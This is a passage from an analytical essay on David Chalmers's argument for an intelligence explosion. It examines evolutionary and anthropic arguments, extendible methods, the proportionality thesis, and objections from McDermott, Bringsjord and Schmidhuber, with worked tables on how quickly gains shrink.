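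Engineers would not have to copy evolution's waste. Much of natural selection's power goes to traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune systems that must keep up with parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. A programmer could select for intelligence alone and test candidates in simple artificial worlds. Shulman and Bostrom thought that this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and saw no good way to tell which. Since the shortfall in computing power might be as large as 30 orders of magnitude, they concluded that this version of the argument probably fails.

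On the other reading, evolution is only evidence about how hard the problem is. If a blind process solved it, the problem can't be extremely hard, and clever engineers will probably solve it in their own way. This version doesn't require an estimate of computing power, but it needs some independent reason for optimism about engineers. Both versions assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve.

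### The observation selection effect

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth seems to support that assumption, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that the assumption does not simply follow from it. Suppose intelligent life is so unlikely that it arises on only one planet in $10^{1000}$. Every intelligent species would still find that evolution had succeeded on its own planet, because nobody exists on the others to notice the failures. Because of this observation selection effect, people would have made the same observation whether intelligence was easy or almost impossible to evolve.

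Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom compare two principles:

- Under the **self-sampling assumption** (SSA), you should think of yourself as somebody picked by chance from everyone in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings.
- According to the **self-indication assumption** (SIA), which Shulman and Bostrom add to the first, the fact that you exist is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist, other things being equal.

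They illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know this, and you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. If you use SSA alone, with everyone in the rooms as the reference class, you should be about 99% confident of heads, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only one person in a hundred would be after tails. If you add SIA, you should start out thinking tails 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. The two effects cancel, so you should now think heads and tails equally likely.

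The same reasoning applies to planets. Suppose there are a trillion suitable planets, that intelligence arises either on 1 in 10 of them or on 1 in a billion, and that you begin with no preference between these hypotheses. Suppose too that each inhabited planet has the same number of observers. Then:

| | 1 in 10 | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Planets with intelligent life | 100 billion | 1,000 |
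| Probability at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under SSA | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under SIA | 99.999999% | 0.000001% |

Under SSA, with intelligent beings as the reference class, every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved on either hypothesis. The observation has probability 1 both times, and the odds don't move. Under SIA you multiply each probability by the number of observers in your position, which shifts the odds by

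$$\frac{10^{11}}{10^{3}} = 10^{8},$$

or a factor of 100 million.

Someone unaware of selection effects would get the same factor. If you chose a planet at random and found intelligent life there, that observation would be $0.1/10^{-9}=10^{8}$ times as likely on the first hypothesis as on the second. So SIA in effect vindicates the intuition behind the evolutionary argument, and SSA undermines it.

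SIA has consequences that are hard to accept, however. Shulman and Bostrom consider the extreme case in which intelligence evolves on only one planet in $10^{1000}$. A believer in SIA should remain certain that this hypothesis is false even if other evidence made it a trillion trillion times more probable. A believer who gives any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must also become certain that we live in one. Many people would rather give up SIA than accept that they can learn so much about the universe from the fact that they exist.

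The factor of 100 million is also a simplification, because SIA counts only observers whose evidence matches ours. We evolved some 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed and see no sign of aliens. If intelligence were very common, it might usually arise sooner, or older civilisations might have colonised the Earth before we could appear. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA is compatible with intelligence arising some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system, but not with its being extremely rare.

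### Octopuses, crows and hard steps

If you reject SIA, you need evidence that isn't distorted by the selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom find some in convergent evolution, where separate lineages develop the same ability independently. Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they could exist even if nothing similar had evolved in other lineages.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large central nervous systems, and they remember well, communicate visually and use tools. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make and use tools. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants,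 whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools too. These separate developments count strongly against the idea that evolving complex animal brains from the first nervous systems required extraordinary luck.

The argument from convergent evolution leaves several gaps. Octopus brains might work in a way that can't scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess program's methods can beat a person at chess but are no use for other kinds of thinking. The common ancestor already had neurons, which evolved only once, and it might have had some other lucky feature that all its descendants inherited. No other species has reached the human level, though this is weaker evidence than it looks because the first species to get there may prevent rivals from developing.

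Shulman and Bostrom also use evidence from timing. The physicist Brandon Carter had argued that intelligence took about four billion years to evolve, not far short of the total time the Earth can support life, although nothing obvious connects the two periods. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would not expect to have arrived so late. So it probably takes far longer on average, and most planets become uninhabitable before it evolves, which counts against the evolutionary argument.

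But the same approach limits how many improbable steps there can have been. Call a step hard if it would take longer, on average, than the planet's whole habitable period $T$. The chance of completing $n$ such steps in sequence within time $t$ is proportional to $t^n$. Among the planets that succeed at all, therefore, the fraction that succeed by time $t$ is

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{n}.$$

People appeared about 4.5 billion years into a period of roughly 5.6 billion. With one hard step, 80% of successful planets would be at least this early. With seven, the figure is about 21%, which agrees with a calculation by Robin Hanson that Shulman and Bostrom cite. With 20 it is little more than 1%, and with 100 it is less than one in a billion. So the evidence fits a handful of hard steps but not hundreds. Under the model, it is also very likely that at most one hard step has occurred in the six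 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

How long an evolutionary step took doesn't show how hard it was. Hanson compares evolution to a burglar who has an hour to pick several locks, where we hear only about the successful burglaries. In those burglaries, a lock that takes a million years to pick on average will have taken about as long as one that takes ten hours on average. The timing therefore doesn't rule out the hypothesis that intelligence arises on one planet in a billion, since a single very improbable step would be enough to make it true.

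The implications for AI depend on where such a step occurred. If the improbable event was the origin of life, intelligence could be exceedingly rare in the universe without being hard to engineer, because computers run on electricity and engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry of cells. An improbable step in the evolution of brains would be a much greater obstacle to AI. Octopuses and crows are evidence against such a step, at least up to their level of intelligence, and the timing of evolution suggests there were few in recent human ancestry. On this basis, Shulman and Bostrom find moderate support for the evolutionary argument even without SIA. Awret slightly overstates their view in saying they concluded that the evolution of human-level intelligence is not exceedingly improbable, because they say that without SIA, the available data are consistent with its being exceedingly hard.

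Chalmers had little to add to their discussion. He was fairly sympathetic to SIA and agreed that selection effects don't undercut the evidence from the octopus. On Plotnitsky's related worry about complexity, he answered that artificial evolution need not copy the whole history of life, only produce an intelligent system by some relevantly similar process, but he admitted that he had no knockdown argument. He gave the evolutionary argument "a secondary role", made emulation the main support for premise 1, and added that one sound argument is enough.

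Chalmers is right about the logic, but relying on brain emulation makes the next premise harder to support, because emulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. He trusts emulation most as a way to reach human-level AI, yet he thinks it gives no clear way of going beyond that level.

### Chalmers's forecast and what came after

These arguments support human-level AI "within centuries". Chalmers's own forecast was bolder. He would have been surprised to see it before 2040 but thought it more likely than not before 2100. Neither argument alone supports the 2100 date. His cautious schedule for emulation ends around 2300, and repeating evolution by computer would take at least a century of hardware progress unless engineers found ways to enormously reduce the computation needed. For human-level AI to arrive by 2100, emulation would have to go much faster than he allowed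 for in his reply, or another route, such as machine learning, would have to succeed.

Chalmers saw reasons for caution about every route. The pioneers of each method in AI had tended to make optimistic predictions, and disappointment had followed. Many of these predictions were not obviously unreasonable at the time, so he thought we should take their failure into account. He quoted the computer scientist Alan Perlis, who said that a year spent in artificial intelligence is enough to make one believe in God. Still, he judged that the balance of considerations favoured the eventual success of AI.

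Chalmers's claim that software was a bigger bottleneck than hardware has held up only in part. Most progress in AI since 2010 has come through machine learning, and developers of large language models made much of their progress by training larger networks on more data with far more computing power. Hardware has therefore mattered more than his remark suggests. But developers also needed better algorithms, including the transformer, the 2017 network design that most of these models use. His narrower point, that one can't predict the date of human-level AI by extrapolating hardware trends, could be true even if AI requires a great deal of hardware.

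Chalmers has a web page that summarises his work on AI and lists papers from as late as 2020. He writes there that the argument for an intelligence explosion "holds up pretty well", and he doesn't give a new date for human-level AI.

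## From human-level AI to superintelligence

Since brain emulation offers no obvious way past the human level, Chalmers's second premise, that AI+ will follow AI soon after, depends on how people produce AI in the first place. Chalmers starts from an everyday fact about computing. Any new product is soon obsolete because something better replaces it, and he expects the same of AI. He spells this out in four steps:

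1. If there is AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, people will have the capacity to extend the method soon after.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI+ will follow AI soon after.

### Extendible methods

Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. He says steps 2 and 3 follow immediately from this definition, leaving only step 1 open to dispute. Step 3 doesn't follow quite so directly. The first AI need only match an average person, while AI+ has to be more intelligent than the smartest person, and a single easy improvement might produce a machine only somewhat brighter than average. Step 3 therefore also requires the method to stay easy to improve across the whole range of human intelligence. The definition doesn't include this assumption, though it is a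 modest one, because "soon after" allows decades of repeated improvement.

The standard method of creating human-level intelligence is biological reproduction, which isn't obviously extendible. Chalmers remarks that having better sex doesn't mean the babies will be geniuses. Genetic engineering might one day make reproduction extendible. Brain emulation has a similar weakness, since making a copy of a brain more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent.

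The other three routes look better. There are several ways to improve almost every program written so far, so programmers could probably improve an AI they had written directly. Engineers who produced an AI by machine learning or artificial evolution could improve the algorithm or extend the process. Chalmers doubted that direct programming would ever produce AI, so in practice his case rests on learning and evolution. Large language models have supported the case for learning so far, since developers have repeatedly extended the method to produce more capable models. The premise requires this to continue past the level of the most intelligent human.

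Chalmers's argument doesn't require the first AI to come from an extendible method, as long as the method that produces it would soon lead to an extendible one. He thinks that emulation, though not extendible itself, would do this. A thousand emulated copies of a good AI researcher, each running a thousand times faster than a human brain, would do a million researcher-years of work in one calendar year. (They would not count as AI+, because he does not treat speed alone as intelligence.) People could also modify the emulations, or experiment on them to learn how thinking works, in ways that nobody could try on a living brain. This research would speed up the search for an extendible method, but it wouldn't guarantee that one exists. Chalmers thinks one does because of a general judgement that if AI is possible at all, it should be possible to produce it by learning or evolution.

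People might also get past the human level by enhancing their own brains. Chalmers lists genetic, pharmacological, surgical and educational means, along with implants and the "extended mind", in which tools in a person's surroundings do part of the thinking. He counts a system as artificial if part of its thinking is nonbiological, so a person with good enough implants would be AI+. Such people might find further enhancements that nobody else could, which could start an intelligence explosion. He suspects this would be only a first stage, because a biological core limits the speed of thought and perhaps its architecture, and later designers would eventually drop it.

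### Is human intelligence near a limit?

Someone who accepts that AI is possible can still reject the extension premise. Humans might already be as intelligent as anything could be, or they might be at a local maximum, where any small change would reduce intelligence even though higher levels are possible. Or greater intelligence might be possible, but people might be unable to create anything above the human level. Chalmers considers these possibilities and finds none of them very plausible.

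Physics and the principles of computation may well impose some limit on intelligence. Chalmers sees little reason to think that human thought is close to that limit, and it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it. Human brains also face restrictions that machines don't, since a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal and an adult brain runs on about 20 watts. Drew McDermott, the AI researcher who attacked premise 3, agreed up to a point. Chalmers reports him as saying that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. The idea is presumably that people built civilisations fairly soon after they became able to, so they are probably nearer the minimum.

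The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, whom Chalmers counts among the four commentators who thought a singularity likely, was less confident. Robin Hanson reports in *Hutter on Singularity* that Hutter wasn't sure whether anything could be much more intelligent than a human, rather than just faster, though he was sure there was plenty of room for improvement overall. If speed is the only possible improvement, there could be a speed explosion without any AI+ in Chalmers's sense.

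Chalmers has two replies to the worry about a local maximum. First, intelligence can vary along an enormous number of dimensions, and a system is at a peak only if no small change in any direction would improve it. The more directions there are, the less likely that is. Second, designers, unlike evolution, can notice a promising design some distance away and go straight to it, without a series of small improvements in between. Chalmers calls this "hill-leaping." He allows that some regions might be unreachable by either method, and compares them to inaccessible cardinals, infinite numbers so large that the usual operations of set theory can't reach them from below.

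That leaves the idea that the human capacity to create intelligence stops at exactly the human level, which looks like a strange coincidence. But it would be no coincidence if emulation stopped there, because emulation copies people, and the same is true of a machine that learns only by imitating them. Stopping there would be an implausible coincidence only for methods that don't depend on a human model, such as artificial evolution or machines that learn from their own experiments. So it matters that Chalmers has some route other than emulation.

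Igor Aleksander set the limit even lower. By Awret's account, he argued that people will not be able, in the foreseeable future, to design machines that are as good as people at designing machines. If he is right, the process that the third premise describes can't start.

### Good's argument as an induction

For the amplification premise, Chalmers turns Good's paragraph into a proof by mathematical induction, a method that establishes a starting case and then shows that each case leads to the next. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let AI₀ be its creator, human or artificial. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. One system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if the difference is at least δ. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is one that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. (As printed, this definition covers only $n>1$, which leaves AI₂ undefined,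 so Chalmers must have meant $n>0$.) The argument is then:

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every $n>0$, if there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every $n$, there will be AI++.
4. So if there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be AI++.

He regards step 1 as true by definition. Step 2 needs a substantive claim, that if one system is significantly more intelligent than its predecessor, it can create something significantly more intelligent than anything the predecessor can create. Let $I(x)$ be the intelligence of a system $x$, and $C(x)$ the intelligence of the best system that $x$ can create. Then the claim is

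$$I(a)-I(b)\ge\delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad C(a)-C(b)\ge\delta.$$

AI₀ created AI₁, so $C(\mathrm{AI}_0)$ is at least $I(\mathrm{AI}_1)$. Since AI₁ is δ more intelligent than AI₀, its own best creation must be at least δ better than that:

$$C(\mathrm{AI}_1)\;\ge\; C(\mathrm{AI}_0)+\delta\;\ge\; I(\mathrm{AI}_1)+\delta.$$

So AI₁ can create a system at least δ more intelligent than itself, and it will do so absent defeaters. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and every later system. After $n$ generations, intelligence is at least $I(\mathrm{AI}_0)+n\delta$, which eventually passes any given level.

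The proof requires both that the first creator can make something better than itself and that each gain carries over in full to the next generation. Three made-up rules for what a system of intelligence $x$ can create show why.

| Best system that $x$ can create | Successive systems, starting from 100 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $x+10$ | 110, 120, 130, 140 | No limit |
| $x-5$ | 95, 90, 85, 80 | Decline |
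| $60+x/2$ | 110, 115, 117.5, 118.75 | Never reaches 120 |

Under the second rule, a system that is 10 points more intelligent can create something 10 points better, so the substantive claim is true. But nobody can create anything better than themselves, so the process never starts. Chalmers calls this a failure of takeoff, and he intends his arguments for the first two premises to rule it out. Under the third rule the process starts, but a gain of 10 points allows a further gain of only 5, and the total soon levels off.

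The definition of AI₀ raises a difficulty because teams build AI systems using what thousands of others have learned. If AI₀ is the whole research community, the first machine to surpass the most intelligent individual may be much less capable than its creator. Chalmers partly allows for this by saying that, where there is no sharp line between AI+ and lesser systems, AI₁ can be any AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator. But then step 1 isn't true by definition, because AI+ could exist without any machine that outperforms the community that built it. The natural fix is to run many copies of the machine and treat them as one system, which is easy with software, but this makes the argument depend on the number of copies as well as their intelligence.

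The induction also does not show how long any of this would take. To justify "soon after", Chalmers further assumes that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than brains, so that each later step takes much less time than the step from humans to AI+.

### The proportionality thesis and the choice of scale

Chalmers calls the claim in the second step the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence, or in some kind of intelligence, always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one for opponents to challenge. It might fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because returns diminish, or because more intelligent systems aren't necessarily better designers. Chalmers defends it tentatively, and the philosopher David Thorstad later argued directly against it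 in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025).

Whether the thesis is true depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers points out that if the argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. Suppose that each generation of machines scores 10 points more than the last on some scale, starting from 100. The table converts these scores to a logarithmic scale, $100+100\ln(x/100)$, and to a third scale, $200-10{,}000/x$, where $x$ is the original score.

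| Generation | Original scale | Logarithmic scale | Scale with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 109.5 | 109.1 |
| 2 | 120 | 118.2 | 116.7 |
| 10 | 200 | 169.3 | 150 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 330.3 | 190 |
| 990 | 10,000 | 560.5 | 199 |

All three scales rank the machines in the same order. On the original scale, every generation gains 10 points and the induction works. On the logarithmic scale, the first gain is 9.5 points and the second is 8.7, so the second machine isn't "significantly" better than the first and step 2 is false. On the last scale, no machine will score 200.

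The machines are the same on every scale. If AI++ means a score of 1,000 on the original scale, the ninetieth generation is AI++ in every column. The choice of scale affects only whether this particular proof establishes that the machines reach AI++.

Chalmers deals with the problem by allowing only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive sense of intelligence. This excludes a scale that puts superintelligence barely above an average person. But intuition mainly gives a ranking. Most people would put Einstein above an average physicist and a chimpanzee above a mouse, but few could say which gap is larger. Equal steps of δ require a measure on which such gaps can be compared. Chalmers is aware of this difficulty and offers a second version of the argument, which replaces general intelligence with specific abilities.

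The choice of scale also affects step 3. A sceptic could say that gains of size δ need not add up to the difference between AI+ and AI++, however many there are. Chalmers suggests defining δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough, because $1.1^{49}$ is just over 100. If each is twice as intelligent, seven are enough. This answers the objection if a hundredfold increase on the chosen scale really amounts to superintelligence.

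One might also doubt that the proportionality thesis applies to every possible system, all the way to infinity. Chalmers agrees that this is reasonable, and weakens the thesis in several ways:

- **The kind of system.** It can be limited to systems with some property φ, so long as each one can create a better one that also has φ, and people can create an AI+ that has it.
- **The size of the step.** It need hold only for one particular value of δ.
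- **The number of steps.** It need hold only for the first $k$ generations, say 100, if that many steps are enough for superintelligence.

With a limit of 100 generations and a target of 100 times human intelligence, each generation would have to improve by about 4.7%. That is much less demanding than endless growth, so objections about what happens near infinity no longer matter. The restriction to φ also helps, because a single successful line of machines would be enough, even if most other designs were dead ends. But Chalmers doesn't say what φ might be, and without an example, the claim that some suitable property exists is hard to refute and nearly as hard to support.

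He also notes that a system much less intelligent than AI+ could start the process if it could improve itself or design something significantly more intelligent, and so on up through the human level. Humans are still the clearest example of a system with that capacity, and he is not sure that anything less intelligent has it.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley observed that what applies to designing machines might also apply to teaching people. Chalmers considered this one of the most interesting responses to the argument he had come across, and he wrote out the parallel in Good's style. He defined a superteacher as someone we teach to be better at teaching than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

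Nobody expects a teaching explosion, although the reasoning has the same form as Good's. Chalmers suggests two ways it may go wrong. It isn't clear that extending ordinary teacher training would ever produce a superteacher. And a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, especially as they approach the limits of what a brain can learn. These doubts correspond to the extension premise and the proportionality thesis. Chalmers says that a believer in an intelligence explosion can argue that designing AI is different. One obvious difference is that teachers must work with the brains their pupils already have, whereas a designer of machines can replace the whole system. That answers the worry about brains, but a machine designer could run into some other limit.

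### McDermott on shrinking steps and limited methods

Among the commentators, McDermott attacked the induction most directly. Because of a misunderstanding between him and the editors, the journal printed a faulty draft of his paper, *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (McDermott 2012). He put a corrected version online. An announcement of the first special issue, *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity*, recommends the corrected version over the printed one and links to a supplement that didn't fit in the journal.

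As Chalmers reports it, McDermott's first objection is that the argument is unsound, because a series of increases that get exponentially smaller "will reach a limit". Chalmers had himself described such a case, in which a 10% increase in intelligence leads to an increase of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines in that series never become more than about 21% more intelligent than their first creator. Chalmers answers that McDermott has overlooked the definitions. In the induction, δ is fixed and positive, and each AIₙ₊₁ is more intelligent than AIₙ by at least δ, so the increases can't shrink towards zero.

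This is correct as a point of logic, but the definition only changes what the machines are called, not how intelligent they are. In the shrinking series, the second machine is 5% more intelligent than the first, and δ is 10%, so the second machine isn't an AI₂. No other machine is either, so step 2 is false from the start. McDermott was wrong if he meant that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, but his example still describes a world in which AI+ exists, no defeater occurs and superintelligence never arrives. Chalmers accepts that a sceptic can question step 2 and says only that this formal point gives no reason to do so. The dispute is therefore about whether gains really do shrink, which doesn't depend on how δ is defined.

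A fixed δ is also a stronger requirement than Chalmers needs. Suppose the $n$th gain is $10/n$ points, so that successive gains are 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5. The gains eventually fall below any fixed δ, but their total still grows without limit. The growth is slow, since a total gain of 100 points would take 12,367 generations, compared with ten if every gain were 10 points. Step 2 would then be false, but the machines would still reach every level eventually, though probably not "soon after". Even if the total did approach a limit, Chalmers's argument would survive if that limit lay above AI++. So McDermott needs gains that shrink fast enough for their total to stay short of AI++, on a scale that both sides accept.

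His second objection is that Chalmers relies on extendible methods, and that no method extends without limit. Chalmers answers that he uses extendible methods only in his case for premise 2, to get from AI to AI+, and that a small, finite amount of extension is enough for that. The induction doesn't rely on them. He thinks more intelligent systems would keep inventing new methods, and doesn't expect any single one to lead all the way to AI++.

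The reply answers the claim that every method eventually runs out, but it is a less complete answer to the rest of what McDermott seems to have argued. By Awret's account, which doesn't specify the version summarised, McDermott argued against the extendibility of all three methods Chalmers finds promising: direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution. He also doubted that hardware is reliably extendible, because breakthroughs in its design are discontinuous and unpredictable. If AI also improves through such breakthroughs, even a small extension of a method might not come easily or soon, and this does bear on premise 2.

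McDermott also tried to support his second objection with complexity theory. The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Computer scientists call these problems tractable. The class NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and the hardest of these are called NP-complete. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, in which case no program can solve every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. McDermott argued that if P≠NP, there is no extendible method.

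Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute replied in their chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They agreed that P≠NP is probably true, but objected to McDermott's definition of an extendible method. He required each improved program to solve, in polynomial time, every problem up to a certain size in an NP-complete class, with the size increasing at each step. They argued that an intelligence explosion only requires a program to improve itself until it vastly outperforms people. According to Muehlhauser, McDermott read their rebuttal and agreed with it.

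Finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is a standard example of a problem at least as hard as anything in NP. People can't always find the shortest route either, and delivery firms manage with good ones. A machine could be a far better planner than any human without guaranteeing a perfect answer. Part of McDermott's point still holds, because some abilities improve very slowly with computing power. If solving a problem takes $2^n$ steps, where $n$ is its size, a computer a thousand times faster can handle problems only about ten items larger in the same time. If designing better minds were like that, faster hardware would help very little, but P≠NP doesn't imply that it is.

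Chalmers also had a fallback argument in case humans are close to the algorithmic limits after all. He asks us to imagine something that could achieve in one second as much as the Manhattan Project achieved in five years with hundreds of geniuses. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so a mind at that pace would think about 158 million times as fast as a person. Chalmers says that such a being would be many levels beyond us, as far as humans are beyond dogs if not quite as far as they are beyond mice, and that McDermott gives little reason to think it impossible.

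Chalmers concedes more here than he seems to, because he had stipulated that speed alone doesn't add to intelligence, so the being wouldn't count as AI++ by his own definition. When Hutter said that speed and intelligence are hard to separate, Chalmers proposed distinguishing gains in speed from better algorithms and then stipulating which of them count as intelligence. The Manhattan Project is also an odd example, because much of the work was building reactors and separating uranium, which fast thinking couldn't finish in a second. A problem in pure mathematics would support his main point that speed and numbers can have effects close to those of a singularity.

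Chalmers said it was mildly disappointing that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought his argument might largely depend on it. One commentator, Aleksander, did raise the issue. According to Awret's summary, he argued that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity, which contradicts the thesis. Chalmers's reply to Aleksander addresses two other points but not this one.

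### Bringsjord and the limits of computation

Selmer Bringsjord thought that mathematics could settle the matter without any estimate of how fast gains shrink. His argument uses a ranking of machines by what they can compute given unlimited time and memory. Ordinary computers belong to a class he calls M2. They can compute anything that can be computed by a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a fixed program step by step. Machines in class M3 would be more powerful. They might, for example, solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no Turing machine can do this.

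According to Chalmers, Bringsjord mainly argues that a machine in M2 can never create one in M3. If people start with ordinary AI, they and their machines will therefore never reach AI++, so one of the three premises must be false. Bringsjord also argues that humans are in M3 and AI is confined to M2, so AI will never reach even the human level.

Chalmers replies that AI++ does not have to be in M3, because computational class differs from intelligence as people ordinarily understand it. If humans are in M2, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein are all in the same class, despite enormous differences in intelligence. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of M2, so there may be plenty of room within it for AI+ and AI++.

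He also questions the claim that an M2 machine could never create an M3 machine, assuming that the laws of nature allow M3 machines to exist. The mathematical result covers a very limited kind of creation, in which the machine uses only its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. An AI that could observe and manipulate the physical world might discover a natural process that no computer can reproduce, then issue computable instructions for building a device that uses it. Similarly, an engineer can explain how to build a Geiger counter without being able to calculate when it will click.

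Chalmers's other two replies concern the claim that human beings are in M3. First, he sees little reason to believe it. Bringsjord gives no argument for it in his commentary, and Chalmers thinks the arguments from Gödel's theorem that Bringsjord had used elsewhere fail. Second, if human beings were in M3, engineers could try to use the same natural processes in an artificial system, as Chalmers also says in his answer to Penrose. Bringsjord assumed that the resources for creating AI are limited to M2, but Chalmers points out that this assumption has little support if the people creating AI are in M3.

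The first reply is the most important, because the main argument applies to superintelligence only if AI++ is identified with M3. Chalmers defined AI++ by comparison with the gap between a human and a mouse, and machines that stayed in M2 forever could still be as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Bringsjord could respond that true superintelligence ought to mean a difference in kind, but his conclusion contradicts Chalmers's only if it uses the same definition.

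The same question of definition comes up in Wiedermann (2012), a computability argument about superintelligence from outside the symposium. It treats minds as evolving, interactive systems more powerful than Turing machines and arranges them in an infinite hierarchy. Human-level intelligence lies no higher than a particular class of problems in that hierarchy, and superintelligence is any level above the human one. The difficulty of some problems in the human class grows faster than any computable function, so faster hardware alone will never keep up with them. That may well be true, but people don't solve such problems in general either. A machine that solved more ordinary problems than people do, and solved them better, could be superintelligent in Chalmers's sense without moving up the hierarchy.

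### Schmidhuber's Gödel machines

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber was impatient with the debate for the opposite reason. According to Chalmers's summary, he argued in his commentary, *Philosophers & Futurists, Catch Up!*, that people should stop discussing the singularity so abstractly, because AI research had nearly reached it. His main evidence was his own work on Gödel machines, which he had proposed in 2003.

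A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with a task, a measure of success, and a formal description of its own code and hardware. While it works on the task, it also searches for a mathematical proof that some change to its code would lead to greater expected success than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. When it finds such a proof, it makes the change. The name refers to Gödel's technique of constructing self-referential mathematical statements.

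In the interview *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber said there was a high probability, in the next few decades, that an AI at or below human level would modify itself into a massively superhuman one within hours or days. He thought so mainly because some of his group's work seemed to be "almost there", and he listed the Gödel machine first.

Chalmers had mentioned Gödel machines in his original paper as a theoretical example of self-improvement that could begin below the human level, but noted that nobody had implemented them and that there were large practical obstacles to using them to reach AI. In 2012 he said that he lacked the expertise to assess Schmidhuber's claim fully, but that experience suggested some caution when AI researchers make bold claims for their own frameworks. He was wary because implementation lagged so far behind the theory, and he asked for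 evidence that a version capable of starting an intelligence explosion was likely to be practical within the next century.

The practical obstacle is that the machine must prove a change is worthwhile before making it, and proofs about how a complicated program will behave in a complicated world are extremely hard to find. This requirement protects the machine from changes that turn out to be mistakes, but it might take a very long time to find its first improvement.

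Even a working Gödel machine would not have made the abstract discussion out of date. The proof it looks for shows that one particular change is an improvement, but not that the improved machine will find another change as large or find it as quickly. A Gödel machine could make a hundred proven improvements, each half the size of the one before, and end up only slightly better than it began.

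## Do gains in intelligence shrink with each generation?

Each generation of machines could improve on the last forever and the total gain could still be very small, so the argument for an explosion depends on how quickly the improvements shrink. Chalmers counted diminishing returns among the "structural obstacles", meaning reasons why machines might lack the capacity to keep improving, and thought they were perhaps the most serious of these obstacles.

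### How much shrinking the argument can survive

Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its creator, and superintelligence means 100 times the creator's level, the multiple Chalmers suggests. The table gives the level of intelligence under three rules for the later gains, with the creator's level set to 1.

| Generations | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last | The $n$th gain is 10% divided by $n$ |
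|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 | 1.55 |
| 1,000 | over $10^{41}$ | 1.21 | 2.10 |

The machines pass 100 in the forty-ninth generation if the gains stay constant. If the gains halve with each generation, they total 21%, and nearly all of that comes in the first ten generations.

Under the rule in the last column, intelligence grows without limit, but very slowly. After $n$ generations the level is roughly $1.05\,n^{0.1}$, so each tenfold rise in intelligence takes ten billion times as many generations. A hundredfold rise takes about $6\times10^{19}$ generations. At one generation an hour, that is about 500,000 times the age of the universe. For the hundredfold rise to happen within 30 years, each generation would have to design and build its successor in 16 trillionths of a second. AI++ would eventually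 arrive under this rule, as Chalmers concludes, but nobody could say that it comes "soon after" AI+.

How close to constant do the gains have to be? It helps to count progress in steps of 10%. A hundredfold rise is 48.3 of these steps, because $1.1^{48.3}=100$. The first generation gains one step. If each later generation gains a fixed fraction $f$ of what the last one gained, the total number of steps is

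$$1+f+f^2+f^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

| Fraction $f$ carried over | Total steps | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.6 |
| 97% | 33 | 24 |
| 98% | 50 | 117 |
| 99% | 100 | 13,800 |

So Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which requires gains to carry over in full, doesn't have to be exactly true. A carry-over of 98% is enough, although it takes 168 generations, while 97% is not enough however many generations follow. A larger first gain lowers the carry-over needed. If the first machine were twice as intelligent as its creator, 85% would be enough.

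This makes the thesis very hard to judge by intuition, because few people have a view about whether a more intelligent designer passes on 97% or 98% of an advantage.

### Chalmers's case against diminishing returns

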